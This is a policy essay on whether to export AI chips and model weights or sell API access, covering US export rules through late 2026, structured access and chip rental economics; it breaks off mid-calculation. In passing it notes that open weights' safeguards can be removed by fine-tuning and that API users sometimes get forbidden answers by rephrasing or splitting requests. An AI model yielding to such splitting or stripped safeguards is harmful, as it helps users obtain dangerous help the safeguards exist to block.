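# Selling access to AI through APIs while keeping the chips and model weights under control

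## What a buyer gets with chips, with weights and with API access

A government can let foreigners use advanced AI through an API without letting them hold the chips or model weights, the hardware and files that the AI runs on. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the supplier's machines and get answers back. The supplier can monitor, limit and cut off that traffic.

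The policy is mostly a question for the United States, because American companies supply most of the chips and the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. China is the only other country on a similar scale. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the two countries' joint share of the computing power behind frontier models (the most capable at a given time) at about ninety per cent. Nearly everyone else who wants a strong model has to get chips, weights or API access from abroad, and what they can do afterwards depends a great deal on which of these they get.

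### How developers make a model and how people use it

A modern AI model is a large network of simple numerical units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. To train the model, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which are specialized processors such as Nvidia's H200. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which takes less computation, by training it further on chosen examples to make it better at law, say, or to make it refuse requests for help with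 a weapon. The model's tendency to refuse such requests is one of its safeguards, and it is stored in the same weights as the model's abilities.

After training, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it, called inference, takes far less computing power per use than training did. Sastry, Heim and colleagues guess in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a single copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on a cheap disk, but an H200 chip has only 141 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes about twenty of them. Serving millions of people takes many copies, so most of the world's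 AI computing power goes into running models rather than training them.

### Four ways to supply AI abroad

A buyer who purchases chips outright gets general computing power but no model. With enough chips, data and skilled people, the buyer can train a rival to the seller's best models, and with a few dozen chips it can run a model that somebody else made. The seller has little physical control over the chips after delivery, though some legal control may remain. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a US rule of November 2026, chips already installed abroad can need new permission if their owner changes their use.

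Governments like chips as a point of control because they are physical objects that few companies make. Sastry and colleagues point out that officials can count them, measure their power and keep them from a given customer, and that large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which shows up in power contracts and building permits. The November 2026 rule relies on this kind of counting. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100 or H200 chips at 16,000 units each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials may miss data centres that are underground or inside other industrial buildings, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what its owner is computing there.

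A customer can also rent chips, which stay in a cloud company's data centre and which the customer uses over a network. People often confuse this with API access, but a renter runs its own software and can train whatever model it likes, whereas an API customer can only send requests to a model the supplier runs. The cloud company can end the arrangement in minutes by closing the account or disconnecting the chips. It knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but to learn what the renter computes, it would have to monitor the work itself, which Sastry and colleagues note would raise privacy concerns. A renter who has finished training a model can copy the weights out before the lease ends, so cutting off access prevents further training on those chips but doesn't take back the model.

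A developer can also hand over the weights, either to one customer or, with an open-weight model, to anyone who downloads them. A customer who has the file can fine-tune it for a minority language or for medical notes. They can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it on requests it used to refuse. The developer cannot take the file back. Anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on at almost no cost, whatever happens to the original, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". As a precedent, they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined ones will find another copy. Theft of the weights would have much the same result as releasing them, though the report says no confirmed cases were known as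 of December 2025.

With an API, the supplier keeps both the chips and the weights. It can filter requests and answers, refuse a customer, and fix a fault for every user at once. Woodward and Rogoyski describe these powers with two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The "panopticon effect" is the power to monitor the traffic through a hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the power to cut somebody off from it. Safeguards hold better with an API, but users still sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, but the altered version stays on the supplier's machines.

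An API answer shows how a strong model handles a particular question, though it doesn't contain the model's weights. A developer elsewhere can collect many such questions and answers and train its own model to imitate them. In this process, called distillation, the stronger model is the "teacher" and the imitator is the "student". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it helps a developer catch up with the leader but cannot by itself put that developer ahead.

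| | Buying chips | Renting chips | Receiving weights | Using an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user train a rival model? | Yes, with enough chips, data and staff | Yes, while the rental lasts | Only with chips as well; the file is a head start | Not on the supplier's machines; it can distil the answers elsewhere |
| Can it alter the model? | Yes, any model whose weights it has | Yes, any model whose weights it has | Yes | Only by fine-tuning that the supplier offers |
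| Can it remove safeguards? | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, fairly easily | No, though it can sometimes get round them |
| Can it keep its data private? | Yes | Partly; the data sit on the landlord's machines | Yes, on its own machines | No; the supplier processes every request |
| Can it carry on after a cut-off? | Yes, until the chips fail or age | Only by moving its files to other chips | Yes, without updates | No |
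| What can the supplier see? | Little after delivery | The customer, the number of chips, the hours | Nothing, once the file runs elsewhere | Every request and answer, and the account |
| What can the supplier stop? | Future sales and support | All use of its chips | Future versions | Any request, customer or country |

### A tax office wants an assistant

The tax office of a mid-sized country with no large AI developer might want an assistant that can answer its staff's questions about the tax code, summarise case files and draft letters. The files contain names, incomes and debts.

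Suppose the office buys chips, three servers with eight H200s each. They come without a model, and an office with this budget won't train one, so it downloads and runs an open-weight model. The files never leave the building. If the chip maker's government later forbids further sales, the assistant keeps working, but the office will have trouble years later when it needs to replace the servers. It also has to employ people who can run them, which many public bodies may find harder than getting the money.

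A tax office that rents chips doesn't need its own hardware, but its taxpayers' files sit on somebody else's machines, possibly in another country. Sastry and colleagues list espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference as risks of foreign computing capacity. If the provider closes the account, the office still has its model, as long as it kept a copy, but it must find other chips.

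The weights cost the tax office little or nothing, and it can fine-tune them on its own past rulings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts downloadable models several months behind the best closed ones, which would matter to a cyber-defence agency but probably not to someone drafting a letter about a late return. The office also gets whatever the developer built into the model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building a fully open search system, gives the example of a Chinese model that may deny the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and notes that running the model in isolation doesn't fix this. A bigger obstacle for some countries is that weights are useless without chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relays a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a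 "Compute Desert" with neither. A tax office in the Compute Desert has to rent foreign chips to run a model it downloads, which leaves it as exposed to the chips' owner as any other customer.

The API is the quickest route and gives the staff the strongest model on the market, with no servers to look after. Each request may send a taxpayer's details to a foreign company unless the office strips them out first. *Project Greenhouse* points out that the supplier can also change its prices, terms and permitted uses, or stop serving the office altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that sees every request doesn't necessarily know a user's nationality, and Anthropic could not sort its users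 in time, as the commentary *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* explains, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so an office that depended on it would have gone nearly three weeks without its assistant.

A careful office would probably use an API for general questions that involve no personal data, and a downloaded model on its own servers for case files and as a backup if the API stops. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar to small and middle-sized states.

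Two dozen chips can run an assistant but cannot train anything near the frontier, so the supplier's government sees no threat in the order if the customer really is a tax office and the chips stay there. Export licensing exists in large part to check those two conditions.

### Export licences, and four positions on what to sell

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer abroad. Most American exports don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, but the exporter must determine whether its product does and research what the buyer will use it for. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. US law defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the country. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau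 of Industry and Security (BIS), also counts the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Shipping chips abroad is therefore an export. With API access, the chips and weights stay where they are and only questions and answers cross the border. Until June 2026 the government had not generally treated foreign use of such a service as an export.

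Governments and their advisers fall roughly into four camps over these choices. The first would keep chips and weights under control and sell the rest of the world access through APIs. The second would export American chips, data centres, models and applications together. *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (Kennedy 2026) supplies the argument for this, which is that lasting power goes to whoever's AI the world adopts. The third is more restrictive and would require licences for API access too, at least for the strongest models and some foreign customers. The fourth, which has many supporters in the countries that buy AI, wants national ownership of chips and models so that no foreign government can switch them off. People don't always stay in one camp, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that it is possible to support controls on chips and oppose them on software.

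Much of the disagreement is over facts. The case for selling only API access is weak if customers can rebuild a model's abilities from its answers, and controls on chips achieve little if Chinese developers advance nearly as fast without those chips. Exporting whole systems is safer if the supplier can keep control of the chips and weights in a foreign data centre. National ownership is worth its cost mainly to a country that cannot rely on another government's promise of access.

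## What US export rules cover: chips, rented computing power and weights

As of December 2026, an exporter needs a US licence to send the best American AI chips to China, or to a Chinese-owned company in any other country. Since 19 November it has also needed one to send them to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. No current rule restricts the sale of model weights, and none restricts API access as such. The government wrote a rule on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it and has now removed it.

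### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first rule in this series on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the rule restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines, mainly to China and Macau. It also covered some products that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that provision the rule would have achieved little, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

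The 2022 rule judged a chip partly by its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow the connections and keep selling a powerful chip. In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that sellers of some chips below the new limits also had to notify BIS before selling them. BIS had seen Chinese companies get restricted chips through third countries, so it extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

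The 2023 rule also required exporters, from 17 November that year, to get a licence to send the chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a "D:5" country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one. The D:5 countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore faced the same restriction as its parent.

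The industry believed the subsidiary could still rent the chips. An article in National Law Review (2026) reports that, as a result, demand for them fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could rent openly.

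### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, then eased that requirement country by country. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, would have needed no licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Licence applications for China, Russia and the other embargoed countries would probably have been refused.

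Dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel and Poland, got a national cap on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to Allied rationing in the First World War. A company in one of these countries could avoid the cap if BIS approved it as a "validated end user", which allowed it more than six times the amount set for its entire country. Orders totaling up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year were exempt from licensing.

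The same rule required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the control also covered weights that developers abroad produced on advanced chips made with US technology. Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. The exemption was hard to avoid because a licence does little to control a file that anyone can download, but it left the strongest Chinese models uncontrolled. The threshold has also become outdated. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

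On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports. The announcement did not mention the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. For the next eighteen months, American developers were formally subject to a licence requirement that nobody was applying.

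The announcement also caused some confusion about chips. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned companies into the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing, and some exporters wondered whether the restriction still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that it did. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had loosened one part of the older system by moving H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review.

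### The remote access rule of November 2026

The replacement rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", came out on 15 November 2026 and took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

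An exporter needs a licence under the main provision if four things are true:

1. It is supplying advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them.
2. The chips are going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
3. That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
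4. The exporter knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one facility. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by renting a Chinese customer 400 chips in each of two linked buildings, even if the buildings are in different countries.

The licence requirement also applies after delivery. If a German company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for German customers and decides in 2027 to rent 800 of them to a Chinese firm, it must apply for a licence, even if the original seller is no longer involved. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips are neither moved nor sold. For new shipments that need no licence, the supplier must tell the buyer about this requirement in advance.

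Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS decides applications case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions apply. WilmerHale notes that the 90-day provision covers data centres that supply "significant" computing power but doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 figure in mind.

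The one exemption is for computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the kind of software that ranks products in an online shop or picks the next video on a social network. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new text, images or other content do not qualify. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation, gives recommender services only the 90 days, after which they need a licence like everyone else. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

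### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

BIS calculates TPP from the chip maker's own performance figures, multiplying the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a foreign data centre can rent up to 757 of these chips to Chinese companies without a licence.

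Newer chips reach the limit much sooner. The ratings below come from a National Law Review article, and the last column applies them to the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most that D:5 companies can rent at one site, or linked sites, without a licence | Most that one customer could have imported per year without a licence under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
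| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 | 1,699 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 573 | 1,285 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 | 747 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 6 |

The 2026 threshold is less than half the 2025 allowance, but the allowance applied only to shipments in each calendar year, so a customer could have built up a large stock over several years. The threshold applies to all the computing power the restricted companies can use at a given time, and it doesn't reset.

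The threshold of 758 H100s is low by industry standards. That many chips draw about one megawatt, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a large cluster, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. They are also far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Even running continuously at their full rated speed, which no real training run achieves, they would need more than four years to do 10^26 operations.

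The limit therefore applies to much smaller jobs than frontier training, such as fine-tuning, distillation and running a finished model for customers. About twenty H200s can hold one copy of Kimi K3, so 758 could hold 37. A Chinese company could probably serve a few thousand foreign users without exceeding the limit, but it probably couldn't run a popular chatbot from Malaysia unless the data centre got a licence.

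### Checking a customer's customers

A chip seller now needs to know who rents from its buyer and who owns those tenants, as well as who the buyer is. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's "know your customer" records, which show who its customers are and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't have this information or refuses to share it, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use. The seller can rebut the presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships.

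This gives BIS some leverage over foreign companies that it could hardly inspect itself. A data centre operator in Jakarta may not care much about American regulations, but it wants to keep buying Nvidia chips. However, the arrangement depends entirely on the data centre's own records, and a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary elsewhere with a nominal owner. BIS included indirect control as well as ownership for this reason, but even an honest operator will miss a well-hidden owner. The legal sources also disagree on how many countries are in D:5. Katten lists 24, and National Law Review counts 22.

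A restricted company might also use the chips through a permitted one. The regulation covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company. In the preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads "for" to include a data centre whose customer is permitted but trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's current term for AI.) Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also treats this as a licence requirement. A preamble generally carries less legal weight than the regulation it introduces, but it indicates how BIS intends to enforce the rule.

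A French company might rent 1,000 H100s in a Paris data centre and sell API access to its own chatbot. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, well over the limit, but this doesn't matter if all the customers are European. If a Chinese retailer subscribes, the French company is providing a model to a D:5 company, and whoever supplies chips to the data centre may need a licence. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips count towards the limit or only the few that answer the retailer's questions. If all of them count, a single Chinese customer could put the whole cluster over the limit, but if only those few count, an ordinary subscription would never come near it.

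So the rule regulates API access only when the chips behind the API are American and located outside the United States. It would not apply if the same French company served the same retailer from a data centre in Ohio.

### Five more countries

A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of the advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers that these countries pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. When reviewing an application, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with American officials, which gives the five governments a reason to improve enforcement and cooperate more.

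Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need this licence. According to another National Law Review article, their suppliers instead report their shipments to BIS every month, listing for each one the parties and their owners, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while its local competitor waits for a decision from Washington. The American company still has to follow the rule on Chinese tenants, which has no exemption for US-owned data centres.

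BIS also tightened its rules for chip factories to make it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. Holland & Knight expects the change to also cause immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that BIS has not already approved, because they cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new terms.

### What stays outside the rules

Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company that could not rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore without a licence can, as far as this rule goes, rent them in Virginia. This may be reasonable, since the government can send inspectors or a court order to Virginia much more easily. The older restrictions on military-intelligence and weapons uses also still apply. BIS (2025) warned in May 2025 that access to advanced chips for training AI models could serve such uses in China and the other D:5 countries, and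 might therefore need authorisation. But a company selling chips to Singapore has to investigate who rents computing power from its customer, while the new rule places no similar duty on a company renting out chips in Virginia.

A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centres, and under the wording of the rule, each cluster would stay below the limit. This wouldn't help much with training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would make them linked under the rule. It would work well enough for answering users' questions, because each copy of a model runs on its own.

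The largest omission is model weights. The November rule deleted the 2025 control on them, along with its extension to weights produced abroad, without replacing it. No standing rule on weights now requires an American developer to get a licence before installing its best closed model in a foreign data centre or selling the file to a foreign company. BIS can still intervene with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It used one to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the letter never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

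It is strange that, under a policy of controlling both chips and weights, the government counts chips abroad down to the 758th but mostly leaves companies to decide whether to keep their weights in the country. Companies have good commercial reasons to do so, since a customer who has the weights has less need to pay for access. But a developer short of money, or one with a very large foreign buyer, might choose to sell them, and under current rules it could do so before hearing from BIS.

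### Whether BIS can regulate a service

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of software on an American server that foreigners use over a network but cannot download, a description that fits an AI model behind an API.

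The November rule departs from the first of these positions without openly withdrawing it. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale doubts that this authority clearly extends to the rule. Its main evidence is that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services, and that Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers. It is hard to see why BIS needed the bill if it already had the power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by 18 November.

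BIS can answer that the licence requirement attaches to chips, which are plainly within its authority, and that export law has long set conditions on what foreign buyers do with American goods. On this view, the rule only adds "renting to a Chinese company" to the list of forbidden uses. This argument works fairly well for new shipments, where an exporter is sending chips abroad. It is harder to accept for the German company with 2,000 chips that have been in the same racks since 2024, because the only "transfer" is a new customer logging in.

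BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from 2023. In the preamble, it says that the 2023 wording, chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, always covered a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The text of the regulation only modestly supports this reading. In the January 2025 version, BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad, which would hold the chips itself. National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive, and data centre operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious reason to object. Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer before they report anything.

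BIS is taking comments on the rule until mid-January 2027 and may still change it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the argument over future rentals, but the bill lapses in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Because the bill concerns remote use of chips, it would not settle whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model in Ohio has received an export.

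## The case for keeping chips and weights and selling access

Most supporters of this policy want the supplier country to keep the chips and model weights and charge foreign customers for remote access to them. Their case grew out of two lines of research, one on chips and one on how developers should share models.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry and colleagues assessed how well a government can control four ingredients of AI, namely computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. They scored each on whether officials can detect it, measure it and keep it from particular users, and on whether it comes from only a few suppliers. Only computing power scored high on every measure. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but a chip that is working for one customer can't work for another at the same moment. Very few firms make the best chips. When the paper came out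 in February 2024, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A finished model is hard to detect and measure, but only a handful of developers can make a leading one. So a government has a good chance of controlling a strong model while the developer holds it, but a poor chance once copies are out. The harm a model can do also doesn't depend much on the number of copies. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can spread even if few people have the model.

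The paper sets out options, and its authors say they disagree about which are desirable. They also list ways chip controls could stop working. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computing power, some dangerous models are small and specialised, and customers who can't buy chips have a reason to smuggle them or build their own.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to turning the idea into law. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's aim as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the leading models, with the threshold set at 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced the rule, and the threshold has since become outdated in the way Sastry and colleagues warned about. The practice of counting chips has lasted longer, and BIS now counts rented ones as well.

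### Structured access

The other idea concerns models. *Structured access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, proposed a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private. The developer would let people use the model through a controlled interface, and would have to restrict what they did with it and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Both tasks are much easier if the model stays on the developer's machines.

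Shevlane's example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could enforce the ban by monitoring traffic and closing accounts. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this with the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that has kept the weights can still withdraw the model or restrict its uses after discovering harm.

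Shevlane was worried about misuse by anybody, not foreigners in particular. He wanted the interface to open up over time, with fine-tuning for customers and deeper access for academics who study how models work. OpenAI alone was deciding which uses to permit, and Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party could take over those decisions, or that governments might eventually ban some uses.

Structured access has largely become the standard business model for AI in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights, partly to protect their lead over competitors, a motive Shevlane noted. Chinese developers such as Moonshot publish the weights of models that are just months behind, so structured access controls only the very best models. Governments have also stepped in, though not quite as Shevlane imagined. The licence that Washington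 demanded for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 depended on the user's nationality, regardless of what the user was doing.

### The argument and its weak points

Applied to trade, the two ideas give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Access to a strong model gives foreign users most of the benefit of AI.
2. Possession of chips or weights gives power that the supplier cannot take back.
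3. A supplier can check who its API customers are, watch what they do and cut them off.
4. Renting earns income for as long as the customer goes on using the service.
5. So the supplier country should sell use and withhold possession.

Critics dispute all four premises, some more convincingly than others. The claim about benefits is close to true for a business that wants help with code or customer letters. A good deal of research also needs only an API. Shevlane cites studies of GPT-3's truthfulness and biases that relied on one. The claim is weaker for a government, or for a company with confidential files. Laura Hiscott, who favours renting over selling, grants in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) that many such users may prefer open models because they are more private and easier to adapt. She adds that most of the best open models are Chinese.

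Handing over model weights is irreversible, but handing over chips is irreversible only for a few years, until they wear out or newer ones overtake them. Researchers are also working on chips that could enforce limits on their own use after a sale. If they succeed, the claim that chip sales are irreversible would be weaker still.

Many supporters think a few years is long enough to matter. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 survey of the debate traces this view to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to shift the balance of power within years. A host government that saw a breakthrough coming could seize the data centre, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Spying would be easier than seizure. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, even though the company was based in the United States. Large clusters in more countries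 could also bring more competitors into the race for advanced AI, each with a reason to cut corners on safety testing. These risks will seem less pressing to someone who expects AI to spread slowly over decades, and I suspect this disagreement over timing divides the two sides more than any disagreement about chips.

The supplier's ability to cut customers off is well established, but its ability to check them is less so, as Anthropic's failure to sort its users by nationality in June 2026 showed. A customer who is saving answers to train an imitation model is also hard to recognise, because this can look like ordinary heavy use.

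The conclusion also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that a customer who can't buy American chips won't get good ones elsewhere. At the end of 2025 this looked fairly safe. Hiscott cites an estimate that Huawei would make 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, well short of demand inside China, and notes that Huawei planned nothing to match the H200 before late 2027. Since then, the American Enterprise Institute's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* has described a Chinese model, released in June 2026, that may rival Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. If that is right, withholding chips no longer keeps China from building strong models, though it may still stop countries that have to import their chips.

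### Renting chips instead of selling them

Renting out chips falls between selling API access and selling the chips themselves, and the proposal is about as old as the chip controls. A year after the first controls, *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, criticized the bans as too blunt because they also stopped harmless commercial buyers.

Two months later Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, gave BIS a more detailed version. Because cloud companies, unlike chip sellers, keep control of the chips, Heim and Egan proposed "know your customer" checks for anyone using enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Cloud companies would also refuse to sell that much to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject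 to special export restrictions. Heim and Egan advised against shutting out whole countries, because customers would go to less regulated suppliers and China would work harder on its own chips.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the case to a wider audience in August 2025, after President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. In RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), they added that each lease renewal would be a chance to negotiate, whereas customers replace purchased chips only every three to four years. Under their proposal, the chips would stay in the United States or closely allied countries.

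Hiscott's article, published in December 2025, a week after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, mainly argues against the idea that foreign buyers of American chips will then use American models. Chinese developers had trained 100 of 103 recent models on American hardware, and AI chips, unlike 5G equipment, can run anybody's software. Chips sold abroad were also unavailable to American developers, who were short of them.

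Hiscott recommends different arrangements for different countries. A country that wants to run open models could rent chips in the United States, and one that doesn't want to depend on distant data centres could have an American developer build and run a service on its territory. In either case, customers could use American models without receiving the weights.

### What 1,000 H200 chips earn

RAND's article counts both Nvidia's chip sales to cloud companies and the rent those companies collect as income from renting. For the country as a whole these overlap, since the cloud companies pay Nvidia out of the rent. A fairer test compares the price a foreign buyer would have paid for the chips with the rent from foreign customers, minus the cloud company's costs other than the chips.

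Selling 1,000 H200s brings in a one-time payment of about $27 million. Chinese companies ordered them at around $27,000 each, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*. Nvidia gives the US government 25 per cent of the proceeds from sales to China, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China* explains, but this doesn't change the total coming into the country.

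Over four years, 1,000 chips offer 35 million hours of use. Suppose that customers pay for 70 per cent of them, or 24.5 million. The landlord's costs, apart from the chips, come to about $40 million:

- Electricity costs $5 million. The chips fill 125 servers, and Sastry and colleagues put an eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, which makes 1.275 megawatts. This assumes another 30 per cent for cooling and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.
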